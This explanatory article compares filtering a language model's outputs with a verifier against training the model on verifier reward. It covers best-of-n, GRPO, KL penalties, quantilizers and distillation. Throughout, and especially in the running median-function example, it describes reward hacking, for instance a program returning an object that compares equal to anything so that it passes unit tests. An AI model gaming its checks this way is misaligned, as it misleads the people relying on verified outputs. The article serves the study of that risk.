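# Filtering outputs with a verifier versus training the generator on verifier reward

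## Two ways to use an automatic checker

In machine learning, a verifier automatically accepts, rejects or scores a model's output, such as an answer, a program or a proof. The model that produces the output is called the generator, and is usually a large language model. Language models make many mistakes, and checking an output often takes far less work than producing a good one, so developers rely heavily on verifiers and use them in two ways.

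Filtering leaves the generator unchanged: it produces several outputs for a task, and the verifier selects which one to keep. Verifier-reward training instead uses the verdicts as the reward for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make rewarded outputs more likely. When the verifier is a program, this training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known example, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model using automatic checks of math, code and logic. During training, the accuracy of the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

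### Kinds of verifier

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and sorts verifiers by what they compare an output with.

An answer checker pulls the final answer out of a response and compares it with an answer key. A good checker accepts 0.5 when the key has 1/2, but a plain string comparison rejects it. Most checker mistakes are right answers rejected in this way. On math, at least 99% of the answers that checkers accept are right, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers.

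Other verifiers run the output. Unit tests, the usual example, feed a program some inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They typically err by accepting incorrect programs, since a test suite covers only some of the possible inputs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. Proof assistants such as Lean are also in this group. Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, trained on the results of these checks. Lean confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement captures the intended problem.

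The remaining verifiers are models. A reward model is a network trained to score each output numerically. DeepSeek trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its models had ranked. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model instructed to assess an output. Judges tend to accept outputs they should reject. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge produced 33.6% false positives (wrong answers accepted) and 16.2% false negatives (right answers rejected) on a set of math problems, and that others approve a response containing only a colon.

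### Filtering, step by step

The simplest filter draws outputs one at a time, runs the verifier on each, and returns the first that passes. If none passes, it stops when the budget runs out.

How often does this give a correct result? Let *s* be the probability that the verifier accepts a single attempt, and *a* the probability that an attempt is both accepted and correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending up with a correct output after at most *N* independent attempts:

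(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The second factor is the chance that anything passes at all, and it approaches 1 as attempts accumulate. The first factor is the verifier's precision, the fraction of accepted outputs that are correct. It does not depend on *N*, so it sets a ceiling that no amount of further sampling can lift. (Iyengar states the formula for a random pick among all the accepted outputs. The first accepted output has the same odds.)

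The other form, best-of-n, suits verifiers that give scores. It draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) traces the standard version to Cobbe and colleagues, who in 2021 generated many solutions to each math problem and ranked them with a learned verifier. With a pass/fail verifier, all the accepted outputs tie, so if at least one passes, best-of-n picks randomly among them and the formula still holds. With finer scores, the relevant precision is the precision at the top of the score range, and Iyengar treats it as an empirical question whether this is higher or lower than the average over all accepted outputs.

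Sampling more does not help if the selection is poor. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on a set of competition math problems. Given enough samples, the model produces at least one correct answer on 98% of the problems, but a crude verifier that picks the most common answer gets only about 43% right.

Neither form of filtering changes the generator's weights. *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) attributes the appeal of best-of-n to keeping the generator fixed and using extra computation only to generate and select outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

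### Verifier-reward training, step by step

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm based on comparing each output with others for the same question. One round of training went as follows.

1. The generator produced 16 outputs for each of 32 questions.
2. The verifier scored them. For math it compared the final answer with the key, and for programming problems it ran the code against test cases. A further reward, with equal weight, went to outputs in the required format.
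3. For each output, the algorithm took the reward, subtracted the average of its group of 16, and divided by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. The algorithm shifted the weights so that outputs with a positive advantage became likelier and outputs with a negative one less likely. A cap limited how much any single update could gain by changing an output's probability, and a small penalty discouraged drift away from an earlier version of the model.

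Then the changed generator produced the next batch. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million outputs.

This example ignores the format reward and gives each output a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If 4 outputs in a group of 16 pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

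A wrong program that passes the tests gets the same +1.73 as a correct one. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that training with an idealized version of GRPO and pass/fail rewards raises the probability of success above the starting model's. Success here means a reward of 1, so, as Gupta and Joshi observe, the result covers anything the verifier accepts, including false positives.

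### What the two have in common, and what they do not

The same test suite, with the same gaps, can filter a generator's outputs or supply the reward for training it. A filter uses each verdict to accept or reject an output, whereas training uses the verdicts to update the generator's weights.

Filtering uses the verifier's verdict to choose which output the user sees for one query, and leaves the generator unchanged. Training uses the verdict to update the generator's weights, which affects later outputs on other tasks, including tasks where no verifier runs. Filtering also needs a working verifier and several draws for every query, while training uses the verifier in advance, so the generator can then answer with one draw and no verifier.

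Developers can combine the two approaches by training a generator on verifier reward and then filtering its outputs. Some methods fall between the two. Rejection sampling, which Lambert calls a close relative of best-of-n, picks the best outputs and then trains the model to imitate them. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two program-search systems from Google DeepMind, put high-scoring programs into later prompts without changing the model's weights.

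### Measuring how far a generator has moved

Both procedures change the distribution of final outputs. Researchers usually compare the size of the change using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

Take a model that answers a certain question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. After training, it answers "yes" 90% of the time. For each answer, take the new probability and multiply it by the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then add up the results:

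0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if nothing has changed, and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, if a model that was split 50/50 between "yes" and "no" now always answers "yes". It also depends on the direction of the change. A move from 50/50 to 90/10 measures 0.37 nats, while the move back measures 0.51. The calculation is the same for a language model, except that the possible outcomes are whole texts instead of two words.

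Filtering also produces a KL divergence from the generator's original distribution, even though the generator never changes, because the outputs that pass the filter are distributed differently from those that went in. Lambert points out that this lets best-of-n and reinforcement learning be compared on one scale. In training, KL divergence is also the drift penalty in step 4, which DeepSeek weighted at 0.001.

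### A running example: accepted errors, exploits and the hacked share

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the verifier is a set of unit tests that only use lists of odd length. A correct program passes. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle element also passes, although it gives wrong results for lists of even length. So does a program that ignores the list and returns an object built to compare as equal to anything. The same trick would pass the tests for many other functions.

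The second and third programs are accepted errors, meaning wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The second is an honest mistake, a real attempt at the task with an error that the tests don't catch. The third is an exploit, a way of getting outputs accepted that does not depend on doing the task.

Now put numbers on it. A generator makes attempts at tasks like this one, with the following results:

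| Output | Share of attempts | Per 10,000 attempts | Share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 2,000 | 90.87% |
| Honest mistake, accepted | 2% | 200 | 9.09% |
| Exploit, accepted | 0.01% | 1 | 0.05% |
| Rejected | 77.99% | 7,799 | – |

The verifier accepts 22.01% of attempts, and about 90.9% of those are correct. The other 9.1% are errors, and this fraction of accepted outputs is called the hacked share. The term comes from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), which calls every accepted error a "hack". The name can mislead, because at the start nearly all of these errors in this example are honest mistakes, and only one accepted output in about 2,200 is an exploit.

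With these numbers, a filter that resamples until an output passes needs four or five attempts on average. By Iyengar's formula, the chance of returning a correct output is 20% with one attempt, 57% with up to four, 83% with up to ten and 90% with up to twenty, approaching a maximum of 90.9%. The KL divergence from the raw generator is −ln 0.2201, or about 1.5 nats, for a filter that returns only accepted outputs, and would be at least 9.2 nats for a generator that produced only exploits.

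The first three columns of the table stay fixed for a filter but describe only the starting point for training, because each update changes how often the generator produces each kind of output. Suppose that after some training the generator produces correct programs 18% of the time, honest mistakes 2% and exploits 10%. The verifier now accepts 30% of attempts instead of 22%, so the reward has risen, but correct outputs have fallen and the hacked share has risen to 40%. Reward hacking is when the verifier's reward rises while success at the intended task falls or the generator bypasses the task. It can't be detected from the reward alone, which depends only on the total that the verifier accepts and not, as Moya and colleagues stress, on how that total divides into correct outputs and errors.

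The example assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output. Moya and colleagues assume this too, though the assumption suits unit tests better than answer checkers. The example also gives every task the same rates, but real tasks differ. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems in the math set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct answer on 96% of them. With the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

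Accepted errors also cluster in particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks for reinforcement learning, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. A test suite with such a gap accepts the same wrong program every time. The 2% figure for honest mistakes is therefore best read as an average over many tasks with sound tests and some with bad ones.

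### The question and three answers to it

When a verifier makes mistakes, how much does it matter whether developers use it to filter outputs or to train the generator? Three views compete:

- Filtering is the safer use, because the generator never learns from the verifier's mistakes.
- Training does the same thing as filtering at lower cost, because it pays once for a search that a filter has to repeat at every query.
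- The choice between the two matters less than the verifier's adversarial robustness, meaning its resistance to outputs that a search has turned up precisely because they fool it, as opposed to its accuracy on ordinary outputs.

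## The case for filtering and leaving the generator unchanged

A filter can only return what the generator has produced. If the generator rarely writes exploits, the filter rarely has one to choose, even if the verifier would score it highly. In training, each update makes accepted outputs more likely in the next batch. The argument for filtering is based on this difference, and part of that argument can be proved.

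### Best-of-n makes no output more than n times likelier

Let *p* be the probability that a single draw from the generator is some particular output. Then:

P(best-of-*n* returns that output) ≤ P(at least one of the *n* draws is that output)

≤ *p* + *p* + … + *p* = *np*

The first line holds because the filter returns one of its own draws. The second holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The proof needs no assumptions about the verifier, so it holds even if the verifier always gives exploits the top score. It also works for a set of outputs, such as all exploits, including kinds nobody has thought of.

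In the running example, 0.01% of attempts are exploits. Best-of-10 therefore returns an exploit at most 0.1% of the time, and best-of-100 at most 1%. In the example's training scenario, exploits rose from 0.01% to 10% of attempts. A filter would need at least 1,000 draws per query to return exploits that often.

Training on verifier reward has no comparable limit, because small increases compound. An exploit that becomes 1% more frequent with each step is 1,000 times as frequent after about 700 steps, and DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. That run produced 5.3 million outputs, so even an exploit that stayed at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 530 times, and the verifier would reward it each time.

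The bound also limits the KL divergence to ln *n*, because best-of-n keeps every probability ratio at or below *n*. For 100 draws, the limit is 4.6 nats. Best-of-n would need at least about 10,000 draws to reach the 9.2 nats of a generator that produces only exploits. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that adding an explicit KL constraint to best-of-n brought little improvement because best-of-n is already constrained unless *n* grows exponentially.

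Training can include a KL penalty too, but the penalty may be hard to set. LawrenceC gave an example in a comment on Buck's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022) on the AI Alignment Forum. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which takes its reward from people's ratings or a model of them.) Suppose a generator is equally likely to write any of 1,000,001 sentences. A million are normal, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one is an adversarial sentence that the verifier mistakenly scores at 100,000. A filter that picks randomly among sentences scoring above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times.

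Training with a KL penalty of weight λ ideally multiplies each sentence's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. To keep the adversarial sentence below half of all outputs, λ has to be above roughly 7,200. But at that setting the best normal sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so training has achieved almost nothing. The example depends on an enormous scoring error, which LawrenceC notes can be removed by clipping the scores, and which a pass/fail verifier can't make.

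### Quantilizers

The idea of bounded selection predates its use with language models. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized it as the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, for example how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks randomly from a top slice, such as the best 10%.

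Taking the top 10% discards nine tenths of the probability and scales up the rest by a factor of 10. No action becomes more than 10 times likelier, so the expected cost of the quantilizer's choices is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. This holds for any cost, including one that the designers failed to write into the utility function. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that if no action may become more than *t* times likelier, putting all the allowed probability on the top-ranked actions yields the most utility. A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* calls best-of-n, a simpler procedure, almost as good.

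Quantilizers also have weaknesses that filters share. Their guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if the generator already misbehaves often. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the bound multiplies across steps. If a filter picks the best of 10 outputs at each of three consecutive steps, a harmful three-step sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

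*Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes quantilization because adjusting one of its parameters seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In best-of-n, that parameter is *n*. If the verifier gives exploits the top score, the filter in the running example returns an exploit 1% of the time at 100 draws, 10% at 1,000 and 63% at 10,000.

### More attempts do not change the hacked share

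With a pass/fail verifier the guarantee is stronger, because an exploit that passes ranks no higher than a correct program that passes. The verifier's precision does not depend on the number of attempts, so neither does the hacked share, which is the rest of the accepted outputs. In the running example, the results for one task are:

| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct output | Returns a wrong output | Returns nothing | Hacked share |
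|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 78.0% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 5.8% | 37.0% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 8.4% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 90.2% | 9.1% | 0.7% | 9.1% |

With a larger budget of attempts, the filter is more likely to find an output that passes. It therefore returns wrong outputs more often, but correct outputs increase in the same proportion. Exploits remain about one in 2,200 accepted outputs regardless of the number of attempts, whereas in the training scenario the hacked share rose from 9% to 40%.

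The result requires independent attempts with fixed odds. If the generator sees the verifier's verdicts on earlier attempts and revises its work, the odds can change from one attempt to the next. The result also applies to only one task at a time.

### Selection uses correlation, training strengthens causes

The bounds above limit how much damage a filter can do. The commenter davidad argued that filtering on a flawed score can also help in cases where training on the same score would hurt. He was replying to Buck, who saw no reason to think RLHF worse than filtering. Human raters favor reasoning that looks impressive, even when it is made up. In ordinary text, though, reasoning that looks good tends to be coherent and consistent with other information, and a model that learned to predict text keeps some of that correlation. A filter that selects for good-looking reasoning therefore also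 selects for some coherence and consistency. Reinforcement learning, davidad argued, breaks the correlation by pushing the model to produce good-looking reasoning directly.

Sam Marks turned this into a toy model in the same discussion, in a comment that credits Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas as co-creators of the example. A generator has three parts:

- A tries to produce outputs that are both true and persuasive.
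- B tries to produce true outputs, with no effect on persuasiveness.
- C tries to produce persuasive outputs, with no effect on truth.

Each part contributes a random amount, *a*, *b* or *c*, drawn from a normal distribution. The generator combines them using weights α, β and γ that add up to 1. An output's truth score is *T* = α*a* + β*b*, and its persuasiveness score is *P* = α*a* + γ*c*. The developers want a high *T*, but the verifier measures only *P*.

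How true is an output with persuasiveness *p*, on average? The two scores have only α*a* in common, so their covariance is α²σ_A², where σ_A is the standard deviation of *a*. The variance of *P* is α²σ_A² + γ²σ_C². For normal variables, the expected value of *T* moves by the covariance divided by the variance for each unit that *P* lies above its mean:

E[*T* | *P* = *p*] = E[*T*] + (*p* − E[*P*]) / (1 + (γσ_C / ασ_A)²)

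If each part has a weight of 1/3 and a variance of 1, and the means of *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 1 and 2, then average truth is 2/3 and average persuasiveness is 1. The fraction multiplying (*p* − E[*P*]) is 1/2, because A and C account for equal shares of the variation in persuasiveness. An output with persuasiveness 2 is one point above average, and on average half of that point comes from A, which also adds to truth. Its expected truth is therefore 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17.

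Training changes the weights instead. Average persuasiveness is α × 1 + γ × 2, and putting all the weight on C maximizes it.

| Method | Persuasiveness | Expected truth | Draws per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1 (average) | 0.67 | 1 |
| Filter for persuasiveness 2 | 2 | 1.17 | about 60 |
| Train for persuasiveness | 2 (average) | 0 | 1 |

The figure of 60 draws comes from the normal distribution, because about 1.7% of outputs, or one in 59, have a persuasiveness of 2 or more. The number of draws rises steeply if C gets better at persuasion. With a mean of 3 for C, matching the trained generator takes about 4,900 draws per output, and with a mean of 4 it takes about 2.7 million. Training isn't always harmful in this model. If A were more persuasive than C, training would put all the weight on A and raise truth to 1.

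Marks doubted that the example captures the failures people see in RLHF, because filtering never goes wrong in it, while real best-of-n does fail when the selection is extreme enough. The toy generator is also too rigid to represent the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which is a reweighted version of the original distribution. Marks worried most about the assumption that the weights have to add up to 1. Paul Christiano shared this worry and pointed out that the assumption leads directly to the conclusion that training always trades truth against persuasion.

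The result depends on that assumption. Suppose each weight can rise to 1 independently. Training then sets the weights of A and C to 1 and puts no pressure on B, so average persuasiveness is 3 and average truth is 1.33, both higher than the filter's. The example shows how training could destroy a useful correlation, but whether it does depends on whether real abilities compete as the example assumes.

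Another commenter, Erik Jenner, raised the more general doubt that filtering may look safer only because nobody filters hard enough to match a trained model's score. Buck thought that neither method is worse in general at a given score, because the outcome depends on how the verifier's score relates to true quality. Researchers have since compared the two methods at matched levels of optimization, but the toy model can't settle the question.

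### The ceiling on resampling

The main objection to filtering is that it leaves too many errors in place. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) raise it in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, arguing against the idea that a weak model could match a strong one by resampling until an output passes the tests. The share of passing outputs that are hacked stays constant, so more sampling neither worsens nor improves the filter's results.

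They tested this on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then checked whether accepted programs were correct with much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Most models produced at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem. On both sets, the weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. For several weak models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, without a filter, so those models could not catch up with any number of attempts.

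Much of the effect came from problems whose tests were poor. Stroebl and colleagues counted 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems on which less than 90% of accepted programs were correct.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost between 0 and 8 points, and returning nothing scored 0. Computation did not count against the score. The best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty was 4 points, it was 5 or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, and at high enough penalties it was zero. But errors built up more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, and their best number could be much higher, especially when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

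Why would extra attempts hurt, if the hacked share is constant? It is constant for each task but not for a mixture of tasks. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, with 58% easy problems that the generator solves 87% of the time and 42% hard ones that it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The easy problems mostly pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go largely to the hard ones:

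| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Chance the problem is hard | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2nd | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3rd | 97% | 15% | 21% |

A program accepted on the third attempt or later is more likely to be wrong than right. Across all problems, the hacked share rises from 16% with one attempt to 28% with unlimited attempts, although it stays constant on each problem.

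Harder tasks make the ceiling much lower. Suppose the generator in the running example solves a task in only 0.1% of attempts, with the same 2% of honest mistakes and 0.01% of exploits. The verifier now accepts 2.11% of attempts, or about one in 47, and only 4.7% of the accepted attempts are correct. Developers have the most reason to sample heavily on tasks like this.

The kind of errors that get through matters for the safety case. Stroebl and colleagues examined 10 wrong programs that had passed the original tests, and the recurring problems were faulty logic, missed edge cases and slow code. One program should have returned the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers, which passed because the tests contained only integers. These are ordinary mistakes rather than exploits of the tests, and a filter lets them through without making the generator more prone to them.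 Stroebl and colleagues also warn that models trained on imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses. The ceiling limits what a filter can achieve, severely on hard tasks, but it doesn't show that training on the same verifier would be safer.

Later work has confirmed the ceiling. Iyengar also found that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass the HumanEval tests. Only 1.5% of wrong programs from the small model Vicuna-7B pass, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result, because strong models write far fewer wrong programs. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, the figure is 12%. But a verifier's error rate measured on one generator can't be applied to another.

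Developers also can't reliably find the ceiling by trying a few attempts. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *ROC-N-Reroll* that a filter's accuracy with little computation generally doesn't predict its accuracy with a lot. They also found that resampling until an output passes is more accurate than best-of-n for the same amount of computation, though both reach the same limit.

Raising the ceiling takes a better verifier, and adding more checks of the same kind may not produce one. Iyengar compared a single language-model judge with a majority vote over nine calls, each to a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the vote raised the average ceiling from 57% to 64%. On the math set MATH-500, the average ceiling stayed at 72% because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

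A filter can also lower the success rate by rejecting correct outputs. Iyengar found that when an AI agent had one attempt at each software issue, adding a language-model filter cut the share of issues it fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%. The filter rejected some correct repairs, and the agent could not try again.

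## The case that training does what filtering does, at lower cost

Filtering leaves the generator unchanged, so a task that takes 300 attempts today will take about 300 again tomorrow. Proponents of training argue that training on verifier reward does the same search once and stores the result in the weights. A short proof supports this view by showing that, with a pass/fail verifier, ideal training produces the same distribution of outputs as filtering, including the wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

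### The ideal result of training

Let *p*(*y*) be the original generator's probability of producing output *y*, *q*(*y*) the trained generator's probability, and *r*(*y*) the reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

E_*q*[*r*] − β KL(*q* ‖ *p*)

The first term is the trained generator's average reward. The second is a charge for moving away from the original, at a rate of β (the λ of the earlier example). To find the best *q*, define a target distribution

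*t*(*y*) = *p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then ln *t* = ln *p* + *r*/β − ln *Z*, and putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(*q* ‖ *t*) = KL(*q* ‖ *p*) − E_*q*[*r*]/β + ln *Z*

Multiply by β and rearrange:

E_*q*[*r*] − β KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = β ln *Z* − β KL(*q* ‖ *t*)

Training maximizes the left side. Only the last term on the right depends on *q*. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible trained generator is *t*.

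Now compare two outputs under *t*:

*t*(*y*₁)/*t*(*y*₂) = *p*(*y*₁)/*p*(*y*₂) × e^((*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂))/β)

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the outputs keep their original odds. A pass/fail verifier gives every accepted output the same reward, so an exploit gains nothing on a correct program. In the running example, the ideal results are:

| Generator | Correct | Honest mistake, accepted | Exploit, accepted | Rejected | Hacked share |
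|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 2% | 0.01% | 78% | 9.1% |
| β = 1 | 39.4% | 3.9% | 0.02% | 56.6% | 9.1% |
| β = 0.2 | 88.7% | 8.9% | 0.04% | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| β close to 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.05% | 0% | 9.1% |

A filter that resamples until an output passes also produces the distribution in the last row. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this distribution the filtered model. It has the smallest KL divergence from the original, here 1.5 nats, of all generators that produce only accepted outputs. It makes no output more than 1/0.2201, or about 4.5, times as likely as it was under the original. At the ideal optimum, exploits therefore could not rise to 10% of attempts, as they did in the earlier training scenario.

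*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states that, for each task separately, the hacked share at the optimum equals the original model's for every positive β. The share pooled over many tasks can still rise. In the mixture that Stroebl and colleagues fitted, unlimited resampling raised it from 16% to 28%, and ideal training with β close to 0 would raise it by the same amount.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the two methods share a target. The original generator acts as a prior, the factor e^(*r*/β) as evidence, and *t* as the posterior. Training approximates the posterior by fitting a model to it, while filtering does so by drawing samples and discarding some. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing the wrong target from approximating the right one badly. An error that the verifier accepts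 is a fault in the target, so on this reading it affects both methods.

There is also an exact filter for scores finer than pass/fail. It keeps each output with probability e^((*r* − *r*_max)/β), where *r*_max is the highest possible score. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes this as a folklore result and notes that the filter rejects nearly everything when β is small.

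The equivalence holds at an ideal optimum, which real training may not reach. The proof allows *q* to be any distribution, but a network can represent only some distributions and uses the same weights for every task. The penalty is also often weak. In the running example, it is 9.2β for a generator that produces only exploits and 1.5β for the filtered model. At DeepSeek's setting of β = 0.001, these penalties differ by less than 0.008 of reward. Dymetman argues that in practice a small β tends to push training toward a few accepted outputs instead of the filtered model.

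### What training saves

Suppose a generator solves a task 1% of the time. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99^*n*, which drops below 5% at *n* = 299. Filtering therefore takes about 300 attempts on every query of that difficulty for a 95% chance of at least one success. If training raises the success rate to 50%, five attempts are enough.

Training does once the search that a filter would repeat for every query, which is called amortization. If training saves 294 outputs per query, a run that generates 5.3 million outputs, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, breaks even after about 18,000 queries. Updating the weights takes extra compute, but even if each training output took five times as much compute as an ordinary one, the break-even point would be about 90,000 queries.

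Training also helps when a filter has no tests to run. Someone who asks a chatbot for a median function rarely supplies unit tests, but a generator trained on tasks with tests can still apply what it learned.

Training, like filtering, needs many outputs when successes are rare. At a success rate of 1%, a group of 16 outputs contains at least one success only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of groups, every output fails, so GRPO gets no learning signal. The savings from training are largest when practice on easier tasks also raises the success rate on hard ones.

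### Best-of-n distillation

Some researchers train a generator explicitly to imitate its own filtered outputs. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, a Google DeepMind paper, begin by working out what best-of-n does to each output's probability. Let *F*(*y*) be the fraction of the original generator's outputs that score no higher than *y*. If repeated outputs and ties are rare enough to ignore, best-of-n multiplies the probability of *y* by

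*n* × *F*(*y*)^(*n*−1)

For *n* = 16, the best output becomes 16 times more likely. An output at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times more likely, and one at the median becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The factor never exceeds *n*, consistent with the earlier bound.

This has the same form as the optimum *t*. Best-of-n is the ideal result of KL-penalized training in which the reward is ln *F*(*y*) and β is 1/(*n* − 1). A larger *n* therefore acts like a weaker penalty.

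BOND trains the generator toward this distribution, so that after training it can generate one output per prompt instead of *n*. One part of the training imitates the outputs that best-of-n selects, which teaches the generator to cover everything the filter might return. The other part rewards the generator's own outputs by rank, which discourages outputs that the filter would seldom return. In tests on summarization, combining the two matched the best-of-n distribution better than either alone.

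Sessa and colleagues reach a large *n* with little compute by repeating the process. Applying best-of-2 to a generator that already produces best-of-2 outputs gives best-of-4, and ten rounds give best-of-1,024. The practical version uses three outputs per prompt, one from the generator in training and two from a slowly updated copy. On Gemma 7B, an open Google model, it reached a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four penalty settings. Google used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

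Repeated distillation also weakens the safety guarantee of best-of-n. Ten rounds of best-of-2 can make an exploit up to 1,024 times more likely, and twenty rounds up to about a million times. Distillation keeps the filter's limit on how much more likely an exploit can become only if developers limit the total amount of selection across rounds.

With a pass/fail verifier, the natural training target is the filtered model, meaning the original model restricted to outputs that pass. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained toward this target on theorem proving in Lean. Their method has a setting that trades success on a single attempt against variety. At one end, it resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which has the same target but tends to concentrate on a few of the accepted proofs. At the other end, it is designed to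 cover all the accepted proofs, and it proved more theorems within 256 attempts than any other method compared.

### When one score is far too high

The two methods in LawrenceC's apparent counterexample use the score differently. In the example, one flawed sentence is scored at 100,000 among a million normal ones scored from 0 to 100. The filter checks only whether a score exceeds 99, so it treats 100,000 the same as 99.5. Training on raw scores uses the size of the score in an exponent.

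Clipping every score at 100 removes most of the difference. These are the ideal results:

| Method | Average score of normal outputs | Flawed sentence's share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 99 | 0.01% |
| Training on clipped scores, β = 1 | 99 | 0.01% |
| Best-of-10,000 | 99.99 | 1% |
| Training on clipped scores, β = 0.01 | 99.99 | 1% |
| Best-of-700,000 | nearly 100 | 50% |
| Training on raw scores, β = 10,000 | 50 | 2% |
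| Training on raw scores, β = 5,000 | 50 | 99.8% |

With clipped scores, training and best-of-n carry the same risk at the same level of quality. With raw scores, halving β takes the flawed sentence from 2% of outputs to nearly all of them, while the normal outputs hardly improve. Best-of-n has the same problem when *n* is very large, because it returns the flawed sentence whenever that sentence is among the *n* samples.

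The example is a good argument against training on unbounded scores, but not against training in general. BOND avoids the problem without clipping, because its reward depends only on rank. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes it more resistant to reward hacking than standard RLHF.

### Reward or imitation

If training only stores the results of a search, developers could skip reinforcement learning and train the generator to copy good solutions. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason not to. It compares an imitator, trained on *n* correct solutions from an expert, with a verifier-based learner, trained on *n* of the model's own attempts and their scores. Each may write up to *H* tokens (word pieces) per answer, and receives a higher reward the sooner it reaches a correct solution.

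With a token budget of *H* and *n* training examples, the imitator's worst-case shortfall is at least proportional to *H*/√*n*, while a simple verifier-based method's is at most proportional to *H*/*n*. If *n* = *H*, the imitator's shortfall grows like √*H* and the verifier-based method's stays roughly constant. The imitator has to learn all the variation in length and style among correct solutions, including the slow ones, whereas the verifier-based method uses scores to determine which attempts to favor.

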